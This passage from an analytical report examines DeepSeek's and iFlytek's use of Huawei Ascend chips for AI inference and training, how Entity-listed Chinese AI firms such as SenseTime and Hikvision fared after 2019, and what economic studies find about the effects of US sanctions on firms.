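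DeepSeek and Huawei have since worked so closely that SemiAnalysis titled its October 2026 study of the 950PR *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. On December 1, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950, with figures from two hours of real traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that requests averaged about 98,000 tokens and each user received about 138 tokens a second. The table compares the 950DT with an Nvidia Blackwell chip, using DeepSeek's figures as reported by TecnoAndroid and 聯合新聞網's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*.

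| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Blackwell | Ascend relative to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens processed per second | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Tokens generated per second | – | – | 42% |
| Revenue per chip per hour | $17.60 | $47.50 | 37% |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |

The 950DT has half the Blackwell chip's memory bandwidth, so generating 42% as many tokens is close to what its memory allows. Better software can't add much more unless the model also changes. The 42% figure also somewhat overstates the 950DT's relative output, which TecnoAndroid puts at about 30% when both chips serve each user at the same speed.

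By these figures, DeepSeek needs 2.5 to 3.5 Ascend chips to replace one Nvidia chip. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had earlier told investors that it took about four, according to a leaked transcript. The gap may be wider for other companies, because DeepSeek could reuse stored results for most of its users' prompt text and so avoided much of the prompt processing, which Ascend is slowest at.

Tenny Song, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, estimates that DeepSeek keeps about 80% of its revenue from V4.1 Flash on the 950DT after the direct costs of serving it. Song treats this as an upper limit for the industry, since DeepSeek may pay Huawei less for chips than others do. The bank estimates the same margin at about 30% for two rival developers, Zhipu and MiniMax. Both companies can now use DeepSeek's code, but it leaves out the systems that store processed prompts and balance the load between machines,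 according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*.

### Post-training

Post-training is partly inference. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers takes most of the time, and machines can do it independently. Adjusting the weights is closer to full training, because all the chips have to exchange their results at every step.

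In June 2026, a team that included Huawei and the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology said it had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) attributed the claim to a social media post by the Shenzhen government. The team says it updated all 1.6 trillion weights instead of training only a small add-on, which would have taken less computation. The chips had ample memory for this, since the weights take up about 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits and 1,000 chips have 128 terabytes in total.

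According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, the announcement did not include benchmark scores, the length of the run or a comparison with Nvidia, and DeepSeek had not commented. It is therefore hard to judge how well the chips did the job. I think the claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence that a developer would choose Ascend for this work if it could buy Nvidia's chips.

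Evidence about DeepSeek's own practice is also incomplete. Huawei said in April that its chips had done part of V4's training, and later specified that it meant the lighter version, V4-Flash. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that Huawei did not say which stage of training. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham estimates that these could handle DeepSeek's inference demand and much of its post-training, but this does not show that Huawei's chips did V4's initial training (pre-training). The V4 report describes training kernels in terms of the internal units of Nvidia's chips, which suggests that Nvidia chips did most of the pre-training.

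### Training from scratch

Huawei's chips are weakest at pre-training, which takes a great deal of arithmetic and needs thousands of chips to work in step for weeks. One slow or broken machine can hold up all the others. If each chip failed once every five years, for example, a cluster of 50,000 would have a failure about every 53 minutes. The developer has to save its progress often, replace the failed chip and restart quickly. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does as much useful pre-training as eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, and as much inference as about three.

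In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly could not complete a successful training run for its planned R2 model on Ascend, even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to Tom's Hardware. The reported causes were unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in CANN. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend for inference.

Other Chinese companies say they have succeeded. Huawei has trained its Pangu models on Ascend chips, using about 6,000 in one run. It reported that the chips used about 30% of their theoretical capacity for the model's calculations. Huawei sells the chips, so it has an interest in the result, but 30% is a fairly low figure. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, a model that generates pictures, entirely on Ascend. Image generators are usually much smaller than the models behind leading chatbots, so training one is a weaker test.

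The largest claim comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. It said in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (another word for weights), on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham checked whether this was possible. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so

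6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950. Cunningham therefore assumed chips like the older 910B. He estimated that 50,000 of them would take about 33 days, allowing for Pangu's 30% utilisation and time lost to failures.

Meituan's claim is therefore feasible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. Meituan says the run never had to go back to an earlier saved version, but it hasn't published the run's length, its failure rate or how well it used the chips. Independent benchmarks place LongCat well behind the best models, at about the level of Google's smaller, cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The claim suggests that Chinese chips can complete a large training run, though probably at a much higher cost than Nvidia's.

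Cunningham estimates that training Kimi K3, a leading model that Moonshot released in July 2026, took a bit more than twice as many operations as training LongCat. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do that in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while the same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in about five. The final training run may be only a fifth of the computing a developer needs, because the developer first has to test designs and train smaller versions. By that ratio, the whole project would occupy the Ascend cluster for about 245 days. A developer could release one such model a year this way, but would struggle to match rivals who release several.

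Unnamed industry sources told Chinese financial media in early November that DeepSeek plans to pre-train its next-generation model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives a similar account, possibly from the same sources. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) reports that the 950 would be the main training chip. DeepSeek has better tools than it had for R2. The 950 can calculate directly in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek trains in, the new libraries fill many of the gaps in CANN, and DeepSeek and Huawei have tuned a 128-chip system together. Stability is harder to judge in advance, because serious faults may appear only after thousands of chips have run together for weeks.

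Huawei expects its systems to be widely used for training in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools*. But Song wrote in December that large-scale pre-training still needs leading foreign chips, despite DeepSeek's progress on inference.

### Access to American AI models

Chinese companies have also depended on American AI models, for example to write code. American AI labs restricted this access before the government did. In July 2024, OpenAI blocked developers in China from connecting their programs to its models. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate, including foreign subsidiaries that an Entity List entry does not cover.

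In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. They returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Chinese companies lost little directly, because Anthropic had already excluded them. But the order showed that Washington can apply export controls to a finished model, and that customers in allied countries can lose access without warning.

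The main substitute is Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A laboratory or government can refuse to release the next version but can't switch off the copies people already have. The models' quality varies by task. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's computer network. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models, Woodward and Rogoyski report. The American models ran with their safeguards off, so the test measured their full ability, which ordinary customers don't get.

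A Chinese company that replaces an American model with a Chinese one can still depend on American chips, because the Chinese model may have been trained on them. Some open-weight developers had begun to train on Chinese chips by October 2025, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025). But Cunningham found that DeepSeek and Moonshot still seemed to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs. The November 2026 limits on renting chips abroad could therefore delay the models that Chinese companies use in place of American ones.

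## What happened to the AI firms listed in 2019

DeepSeek could legally buy Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market while it was learning to use Huawei's. The speech-recognition company iFlytek could not, because BIS had put it on the Entity List in October 2019, along with the facial-recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu and the camera maker Hikvision. None of the three that publish regular accounts has since had lower annual sales than in 2019. The listing did little visible harm until AI companies began to need large numbers of the best chips, around the end of 2022. By then, the Chinese local governments that bought much of the country's surveillance equipment were also short of money.

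### The reason for the listing and the firms' responses

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) listed 28 organisations, eight of them technology companies. The Commerce Department said these companies were "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" against Uighurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. According to Hawkins's *Banned, But Not Broken* (2020), this was apparently the first time Washington had used the list over human rights. IPVM, a website that covers the surveillance industry, had found at least eight projects in which Chinese police asked for equipment to detect Uighurs.

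SenseTime denied any part in the repression, although its chief executive had told Bloomberg a month earlier that police bought its technology through third parties. In 2018 it had sold its 49% stake in SenseNets, a joint venture that left location data on more than 2.6 million people in Xinjiang unprotected on the internet. *The Trump Administration Blacklisted Chinese A.I. Startups* (Elegant, 2019) reports that the other firms mostly stressed how well they had prepared. Hikvision said that it relied little on US products and had been preparing for a ban for more than a year. iFlytek said it had contingency plans, and its chief executive told staff, "We will not be strangled." Megvii said there were "no grounds" for its listing and was already setting up an ethics committee.

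### Why the first shock was mild

SenseTime's facial recognition ran on servers with chips from American companies such as Intel and Nvidia. Megvii and Yitu did similar work and probably used similar servers. All three could keep using the servers and software they already had. A SenseTime board member told Hawkins that the company also had "a sufficient level of hardware reserve", but the company would not say how long the reserve would last.

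Listed firms could also still buy American chips. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, believed that some bought them from unofficial resellers abroad, in sales that would have needed a licence. Other purchases were probably legal under the 25% rule on American content. BIS barred Huawei from using this rule in 2020 but let the AI firms keep using it for two more years.

The firms' products did not need the best chips either. Take an illustrative face-recognition network that uses 8 billion operations per image. A chip that does 10 trillion operations a second could in principle check about 1,250 images a second. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per image, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the network. SenseTime had 200 million faces to study by 2017, so going through them 20 times would take

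3 × 8 billion × 200 million × 20 ≈ 10²⁰ operations

A single Nvidia A100 from 2020, running at a third of its peak speed, would finish a training run of about 10²⁰ operations in 11 days. Meituan's training run for LongCat used about 10²⁵ operations, 100,000 times as many.

Hikvision needed fast chips even less, since a camera only runs networks that are already trained. In October 2021 it told investors that it was deliberately holding large stocks and adding back-up suppliers, according to ITHome's *海康威视：汽车电子业务不蹭热门概念，前三季度创新业务同比增长 88.6%* (2021). It cited a worldwide shortage of parts and power cuts at suppliers, but the same policy also protects against a ban. Hikvision considered the stock fairly safe to hold because its products stay on sale for years.

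SenseTime also benefited when BIS narrowed its listing in 2020 from SenseTime in general to one subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The company's lawyers concluded that the parent and the other subsidiaries could deal freely with American suppliers. Before its 2021 share sale, SenseTime told investors that the listing had not materially harmed its business. Beijing SenseTime owned 68 of the 100 patents the group considered material, but a group can keep patents in one subsidiary and buy servers through another. The suspended Affiliates Rule would not close this gap, because it does not cover a listed firm's parent or sister companies.

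The Entity List did not stop Americans from investing, and PitchBook's data still showed Qualcomm, Fidelity, Silver Lake and Tiger Global as SenseTime shareholders in May 2020. That November, Feng and Xue (2020) judged in *China's AI unicorns overcame US tech ban but face bigger challenge* that the supply chains of SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu had suffered less damage than the firms had feared.

### When the best chips became necessary

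The US restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese companies that were not on the Entity List could no longer buy Nvidia's H100, but they could still buy the slower chips Nvidia made for China, the A800, the H800 and later the H20. Firms on the list could not buy these either. BIS also added footnote 4 to the entries for iFlytek, Megvii, Yitu and Beijing SenseTime, which extended the foreign direct product rule to their purchases.

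SenseTime may have avoided some of this through its unlisted subsidiaries, if its lawyers were right. It has since turned towards Chinese chips as well. It plans five domestic clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, according to Caixin's *商汤上半年营收扭亏 三年以上应收账款占比近五成* (2026). It is also working on a computing centre in Hong Kong that should reach 40,000 PFLOPS by 2030, according to The Standard's *China's SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing* (2026). That would equal about 40,000 H100s if the target refers to 16-bit numbers, but far fewer if it refers to lower precision. iFlytek has gone much further, training its main models on Chinese chips since 2024.

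### iFlytek's move to Huawei chips

iFlytek told foreign reporters that it would have been happy to use Nvidia's chips and began work on alternatives after the 2019 listing, according to Tostevin (2025), in *Beijing Bytes Back*. Its work with Huawei on AI computing dates only from early 2023. That October iFlytek said that Huawei's Ascend 910B had reached the level of Nvidia's A100, as reported by Li, in *Huawei's AI chip Ascend 910B reaches the benchmark of Nvidia A100*. This may have been fair as a description of peak speed, but iFlytek later acknowledged that training on the Ascend had started out far less efficient.

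The two companies assembled a joint team of several hundred people, according to iFlytek's annual report, *2023 年年度报告* (2024). The team had to link about 10,000 chips with a fast network, make the chips exchange data while they calculated, and rewrite kernels. In October 2023 the companies launched a computing platform called Feixing-1. iFlytek released Spark V3.5, the first model trained on it, on January 30, 2024. A second platform, Feixing-2, began operating in early 2025. iFlytek also works with the Chinese chip designers Hygon and Cambricon.

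iFlytek has published several figures for the training efficiency of Ascend chips relative to Nvidia's. The first two rows of the table come from iFlytek's *科大讯飞股份有限公司投资者关系活动记录表* (2025), a record of an investor meeting in April 2025. The third comes from its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, quoted by Jiang, in *iFlytek says using local chips in AI models extends development time*. The last column shows how many Ascend chips would do the work of one Nvidia chip.

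| Nvidia chip | Ascend efficiency at first | Ascend efficiency later | Ascend chips per Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 55% | 85% | 1.8, then 1.2 |
| A100, several kinds of model | 30–50% | 85–95% | 2.0–3.3, then 1.1–1.2 |
| A800 | 25% | 73% | 4.0, then 1.4 |

An A800 does arithmetic as fast as an A100, so the third row probably describes a different kind of training. At the time, iFlytek was learning to train reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before they answer, and the Ascend software may have handled such models badly at first.

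The A100 is also a weak chip to compare against. ChinaTalk's conversion counts an A800 as about a third of an H800, so an Ascend 910B at 85% of an A100 does roughly a quarter of an H800's work. Matching a cluster of 2,000 H800s, which an unlisted developer could buy in 2023, would take about 7,500 Ascend chips.

iFlytek told investors that adapting its software had put its models two to three months behind the industry's best. Jiang reports that Liu put the delay at three months and blamed the extra computing needed and Nvidia's more mature software. One release fits this. On April 20, 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, iFlytek upgraded its Spark X1 model, which it said matched R1 and OpenAI's o1 in overall performance, according to The Star's *No need for Nvidia* (2025). These were iFlytek's own comparisons.

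X1 has 70 billion parameters, against 671 billion for R1. iFlytek presents the small size as an advantage for customers, who need 16 Ascend 910B chips to adapt X1 to their own work and 256 to adapt R1. A developer short of computing power would also build a small model. Both points apply to Spark-X2.6, which iFlytek released in October 2026. It has 293 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and runs on a cluster of 10,000 Chinese chips, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026). Liu said it does better in customers' work than its public benchmark scores suggest, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

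iFlytek acknowledges that the move cost money as well as time, but its investor record gives no total. In the first quarter of 2024 it spent about 300 million yuan more than a year earlier on large models, their marketing and a supply chain free of foreign control, according to iFlytek (2024). Its quarterly profit fell by 242 million yuan, though about half of the fall came from smaller gains on shares it owned, including some in Cambricon.

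In April 2025, iFlytek told investors that computing power was no longer limiting it and that its spending on training would not rise much for some time. Five months later, it set aside 2.4 billion yuan of a planned 4-billion-yuan share sale to rent Chinese computing power, according to Caixin Global's *iFlytek Redirects $337 Million to Boost Domestic AI Computing Amid U.S. Sanctions* (2025). That is 45% of its 2025 research spending, which Quartr's *iFLYTEK (002230) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026) puts at 5.36 billion yuan.

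Only part of the 2.4 billion yuan is a cost of the listing, because iFlytek would also have had to pay to rent Nvidia chips. If Ascend chips cost as much per hour as A800s and were 73% as efficient, about 650 million yuan would pay for the inefficiency. The listing would cost iFlytek more than that if it could otherwise have rented newer Nvidia chips at a good price.

### Government budgets, price competition and investment bans

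SenseTime's revenue fell from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023, mostly because of its "smart city" business, which sells camera systems to local governments and roughly halved in 2022. A shortage of chips probably wasn't the main cause, because chip controls should have hurt its generative AI business most, since that needs far more computing, yet that business grew. Surveillance made up 53.8% of AI applications in China in 2019, according to figures in Feng and Xue. They reported in 2020 that the surveillance market was already saturated and that competition was increasing because more companies could make good enough software.

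Customers have also been slow to pay. Caixin found that in June 2026 SenseTime's customers owed it 3.26 billion yuan on bills more than three years old, or 46.3% of everything they owed. That puts the total at about 7 billion yuan, more than a year's sales. iFlytek said in 2025 that government bodies owed most of its unpaid bills, although it expected few to default.

iFlytek's worst quarter is easy to misread. Its revenue fell by 17.6% in the first quarter of 2023, and it made a loss, according to iFlytek (2023). This was soon after the October 2022 controls. But revenue for the first half was down only 2.3%, according to its half-year report (2023), which means that it grew by almost 10% in the second quarter. Feixing-1 was not ready until October, so a chip shortage can hardly explain both quarters. China's wave of Covid infections that winter and slow government orders are likelier causes.

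Hikvision lost customers more than suppliers. A separate US law barred federal agencies from buying its equipment from August 2019, two months before the listing, and in 2022 US regulators stopped approving its new models for sale. In 2021 Hikvision said its business in the United States and Canada was relatively weak because of the technology conflict. In China, tight government budgets and the pandemic were delaying projects. Its total sales still grew by 32% in the first nine months of that year.

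Other US restrictions targeted the firms' finances. In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from trading SenseTime's shares, days before the company planned to sell them in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale but completed it that month. Megvii had hoped to raise between $500 million and $1 billion in Hong Kong in 2019. After the Entity List decision, Goldman Sachs, a sponsor of the sale, said it was "evaluating" its role, and the sale never happened. The decision probably contributed, but being on the Entity List does not by itself prevent a firm from going public in China. The US added CloudWalk, another facial-recognition company, to the list in 2020, and CloudWalk sold shares in Shanghai in 2022.

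### How the five firms have recovered

The table gives revenue, profit and research spending in billions of yuan. The 2018 and 2019 figures, and the latest research figures for Hikvision and SenseTime, come from the companies' annual reports and share prospectuses. The latest revenue and profit figures come from ITHome's *海康威视 2026 年三季度归母净利润 50.16 亿元，同比增长 36.97%* (2026) for Hikvision, ITHome's *科大讯飞 2026 年三季度归母净利润 2.26 亿元，同比增长 31.05%* (2026) for iFlytek, and SenseTime (2026) for SenseTime. A dash means the firm publishes no current figure.

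| Firm | Revenue 2018 | Revenue 2019 | Latest revenue | Net profit, same period | Research spending, 2019 and latest year | Year sales regained 2019 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | 49.8 | 57.7 | 74.0 (January to September 2026) | 12.9 | 5.5; 11.9 (2024) | never fell below it |
| iFlytek | 7.9 | 10.1 | 18.2 (January to September 2026) | 0.02 | 2.1; 5.4 (2025) | never fell below it |
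| SenseTime | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 (January to June 2026) | 0.6 | 1.9; 4.1 (2024) | never fell below it |
| Megvii | 0.9 | 1.3 | – | – | – | unknown |
| Yitu | 0.3 | 0.7 | – | – | – | unknown |

SenseTime's 2019 revenue of 3.0 billion yuan was about $440 million, much less than the $750 million that Hawkins took from PitchBook at the time.

Hikvision has done best. Its survival was never in doubt, and it still makes large profits, but its growth has slowed. Its sales in the first nine months of 2026 were 33% higher than in the same months of 2021, which is growth of about 6% a year. Its technical level is hard to measure from outside, but it kept a gross margin of 46% in 2021, which suggests that customers did not see its cameras as second-rate. It is still building up stock, and its operating cash flow fell by 47% in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because it bought more parts.

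iFlytek's sales in 2025 were 2.7 times their 2019 level, at 27.1 billion yuan, although they grew by only about 7% in total between 2021 and 2023. Its profits are much weaker. It earned about 1.6 billion yuan in 2021 and 839 million in 2025, according to iFlytek's *2025年年度报告* (2026), its annual report. Without one-off items, which included 636 million yuan in government subsidies before tax, the 2025 profit was 264 million. iFlytek then lost 204 million yuan in the first half of 2026, according to iFlytek's *科大讯飞股份有限公司 2026 年半年度报告摘要* (2026), and a profit in the third quarter barely made up for it. ITHome links the weak underlying result to research spending, which rose by nearly 400 million yuan in that quarter to more than a quarter of revenue. Technically, iFlytek is a few months behind by its own account, and probably further behind in the size of model it can afford to train.

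SenseTime, a world leader in facial recognition in 2019, survived by shifting from computer vision to generative AI. In the first half of 2026, generative AI brought in nearly 80% of its revenue and computer vision only 17%. Its profit of 617 million yuan was its first since it went public, but it came from the rising value of AI companies it had invested in. Its adjusted result, which excludes such gains, was a loss of 386 million yuan. Its workforce fell from about 6,100 at the end of 2021 to about 3,800 at the end of 2024. SenseTime is now one of many Chinese developers of large models, though it says its models match or beat those of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek on several benchmarks.

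Of China's four best-known facial-recognition start-ups, only SenseTime and CloudWalk have gone public, according to TMTPost's *商汤的6亿利润，从哪来？*. Megvii and Yitu both applied to sell shares in Shanghai but gave up. Their prospectuses showed that in 2019 Megvii lost 6.6 billion yuan on revenue of 1.3 billion and Yitu lost 3.6 billion on 0.7 billion, though much of these losses came from an accounting charge for the rising value of investors' shares. Neither has become a leading developer of large language models, and outsiders cannot tell whether their sales have held up without current accounts.

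## What statistical studies find about sanctioned firms

Sales at Hikvision and iFlytek never fell below their 2019 level after BIS listed them, but those figures don't show how much they would have sold without the listing. Economists have tried to estimate the effects of a listing by comparing large groups of listed firms with similar unlisted ones. They find that listed firms sell much less than their peers for at least five years but mostly stay in business, and that they replace many American suppliers with Chinese ones. Economists disagree about whether a listing makes firms do more research.

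### Comparing listed and unlisted firms

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in unlisted firms from the change in listed ones. Here is an invented example with revenue in millions of yuan:

| | Year before the listing | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed firm | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
| Similar unlisted firm | 1,000 | 1,300 | +300 |
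| Difference | | | −400 |

If the listed firm would otherwise have grown like the unlisted one, its revenue would have been 1,300 million yuan. The listing therefore cost it 400 million, or 31% of its expected revenue, while its own accounts show a fall of only 10%. This method can also reveal a loss when the accounts show growth. If the listed firm had reached 1,100 million, its sales would have been a record but still 15% below the expected 1,300 million.

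This comparison is valid only if the two firms would have grown at the same rate without the listing. Economists can't test this directly, so they check whether listed and unlisted firms grew in parallel in earlier years. They also have to choose the unlisted firms carefully, because BIS does not pick its targets at random. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that more productive firms and those with larger government subsidies were more likely to be listed. BIS also adds firms at different dates. A firm listed in 2018 is a poor comparison for one listed in 2020, since the 2018 firm may still be shrinking. Newer versions of the method therefore compare each listed firm only with firms that BIS has not yet listed.

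Economists usually run these comparisons on the logarithm of revenue, so that a loss of half counts equally for large and small firms. In the example, the difference in logarithms is

ln(900 ÷ 1,000) − ln(1,300 ÷ 1,000) ≈ −0.37

or 37 log points. For small changes, log points are almost the same as percentages, but for large falls they overstate the loss. The true loss here is 1 − e^(−0.37), which is 31%. Several of the studies below give log points as if they were percentages.

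### How much listed firms shrink

The January 2026 MITRE study by Albertson and colleagues is the broadest study of the finances of firms on the Entity List. Of the list's 1,227 Chinese entries, they found 660 in Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts, but only 149 had enough data to analyse. The study covers 2012 to 2024 and compares these firms with others drawn from a pool of about 115,000 Chinese companies in the same industries that are not on the list.

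The table gives the falls as the study reports them, and what they would be if the reported numbers are log points.

| Outcome | Reported fall | Fall if the number is in log points |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, average over five years | 58% | 44% |
| Revenue, one year after listing | 35% | 30% |
| Revenue, five years after listing | 82% | 56% |
| Employees, average over five years | 33% | 28% |
| Employees, five years after listing | 64% | 47% |
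| Total assets, average | 36% | 30% |
| Cash, average | 51% | 40% |
| Patents, licences and other intangible assets, average | 61% | 46% |

Albertson and colleagues took logarithms of these outcomes but do not say whether they converted the results back into percentages. The revenue figures suggest that they did not. If the loss grew steadily from 35 to 82 log points, it would average about 58, the average they report. If 35% and 82% were true percentages, the same calculation would give about 66%. This evidence is weak, because the loss may not have grown steadily and the employment figures don't fit either reading well. The lower numbers in the right-hand column are probably closer to the truth, though they still show a very large loss.

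Albertson and colleagues suggest three reasons why restricting what a firm buys would also cut its sales. Its products may get worse without American parts, customers may avoid a company that the US government has singled out, or the firm may be unable to make enough to fill its orders. Their data can't separate these explanations.

Listed firms seem to have treated the shock as temporary at first. They drew on their cash, and they cut staff more slowly than sales fell, so each employee brought in less revenue. The study finds no significant change in their buildings and machines. Intangible assets fell sharply and then partly recovered in the fourth and fifth years, perhaps because the firms were filing more patents.

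The solvency ratio, usually a firm's own capital as a share of its total assets, did not change significantly. This fits the other results, because a firm that sheds assets and debts at a similar rate keeps about the same ratio. Listing may still cause financial strain, as Huang and colleagues, summarised by Albertson and colleagues, linked export controls to more financial distress and less stable cash flow.

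Profit per yuan of sales rose, which is hard to explain because the cost of goods sold fell by less than revenue (44% against 58%, as reported), and that should have reduced profit margins. The estimates come from separate calculations with varying numbers of observations, so they may describe somewhat different firms.

The study also breaks the results down by industry, using a matching method that works better with few firms. Revenue fell in every industry, and fastest in the electronics and computer industries, which depend most on American parts. Costs rose at electronics firms. But assets and debts in both industries did not change significantly, possibly because of state support.

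### Why the average may not fit a particular firm

Albertson and colleagues included a firm only if it had at least three years of accounts after BIS listed it. This excludes firms that closed soon after listing, so a finding that the remaining firms were solvent is partly a result of how they chose the sample. Orbis can't show which firms closed, because a company that disappears from it may have gone bankrupt, or may just have stopped borrowing from foreign lenders and so no longer need a credit rating.

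The five-year results come only from firms that BIS listed before 2020, so they exclude those added in 2023 and 2024. Hayakawa and Yang count 114 new Chinese entries in 2018 and 2019, and BIS had added few before that. Since only about one entry in eight had enough data for the MITRE study, the 82% figure probably rests on a few dozen firms. Those firms were also under looser rules for much of the time, because most could still buy foreign-made goods with a small share of American content.

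The average firm in the study is also small, with revenue of about 700 million yuan and 637 employees before listing. Huawei's revenue in 2019 was more than 1,200 times as large, and even SenseTime's was four times as large. A company of that size can hardly design its own processor or assign hundreds of engineers to moving its software to new chips, as Huawei and iFlytek did. The large firms are also more important to Beijing, so they can expect more help.

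A listed firm's sales can also fall because its group moves business elsewhere. Suppose a group sells 1 billion yuan of equipment through a listed company, then moves half of the orders to a new subsidiary. The listed company's revenue halves, but the group's total sales stay the same. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see such moves. The result depends heavily on how common they are, since unlisted subsidiaries can still buy American goods.

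Unlisted firms may not be a reliable comparison either. If customers leave a listed firm for its unlisted rivals, those rivals grow faster than they otherwise would, and the method exaggerates the listed firm's loss. Sanctions had the opposite effect on unsanctioned firms in Russia after 2014. According to Nigmatulina, an economist whom Albertson and colleagues cite, those firms found it harder to borrow, while the revenue of sanctioned firms rose because the state compensated them with subsidies, contracts and loans.

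### Finding new suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, tracks links between customers and suppliers for three years before and after BIS put a Chinese customer on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. The links come from FactSet Revere, a database that draws on company filings, press releases and news reports.

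American suppliers withdrew from unlisted Chinese firms as well as listed ones. After BIS listed one of their Chinese customers, they ended between 50% and 75% more relationships with *other* Chinese customers than similar American firms did, and formed fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues report the drop in new relationships as 60% to 68%, but their coefficients of −0.47 and −0.52 imply drops of 38% and 41%, so they appear to have converted them with the wrong sign. The suppliers may have feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods on to a listed one, which could make the supplier liable. They may also have expected BIS to list more of their customers.

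If unlisted Chinese firms also lost American suppliers, the comparison group was hurt too, and the MITRE results understate how much the controls as a whole hurt listed firms.

The average affected American supplier lost $857 million in market value in the 20 trading days after the announcement, for a total of about $130 billion across all affected suppliers. Its revenue then fell by about 8%, and it did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the Chinese ones it lost.

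Chinese buyers adapted better. Listed firms formed about 50% to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than comparable unlisted firms, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. The share of Chinese companies among their suppliers rose by about 35%, while the American share fell by about a quarter. For a firm that started at the sample averages for listed firms, the Chinese share would rise from 43% to about 58%, and the American share would fall from 35% to about 26%.

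That still leaves the listed firm with many American suppliers three years later. Some of these suppliers probably had licences or sold through channels that the listing did not cover. The database also counts all links equally, so replacing Nvidia with a cable maker would look like a full substitution. The estimates are based on only 211 yearly observations of listed firms, or about 30 firms if each appears in all seven years. Some American links may also have continued after disappearing from public filings, since listed firms and their suppliers had good reasons to stop publicising them.

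Among companies in allied countries such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, those that sold to a listed Chinese firm also increased their revenue, by about 14% to 17% relative to those that did not. For all non-American suppliers, the gain was under 5% and barely significant. Crosignani and colleagues attribute the larger gain to listed firms buying more from allied suppliers, and give ASML's sales of lithography machines as an example. But they measured the suppliers' total revenue, not their sales to the listed firms, so some of the growth may have come from other customers.

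The study's data on relationships end in the third quarter of 2023. Since then, the United States has applied its export controls to more foreign-made goods, and the Netherlands has restricted sales of some ASML machines. Firms that BIS lists now will probably find it harder to switch to suppliers in allied countries than the firms in the study did.

### Whether listed firms do more research

Economists have found evidence that firms spend more on development after losing access to a part, that they spend less, and that their spending does not change. A firm might spend more to develop its own version of the part, or less because its sales have fallen and it has lost contact with the people who knew how the part worked.

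Chinese firms filed 9.9% fewer patents after BIS listed them between 2013 and 2019, according to the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024). The paper used patent records of about 28,000 Chinese firms and matched each listed firm with unlisted firms in the same field that had a similar patent history. With more weight on patents that others cited more often, the fall was 14.0%, so quality probably dropped too.

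The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Listed firms that had never done so filed more patents than before, mainly because more of them filed at least one in a given year. Between 2002 and 2012, American inventors contributed to about a third of the patents that Chinese applicants obtained from the US and European patent offices or under the international patent treaty. After being listed, firms worked with fewer American inventors and somewhat fewer Europeans, but with more from richer Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea.

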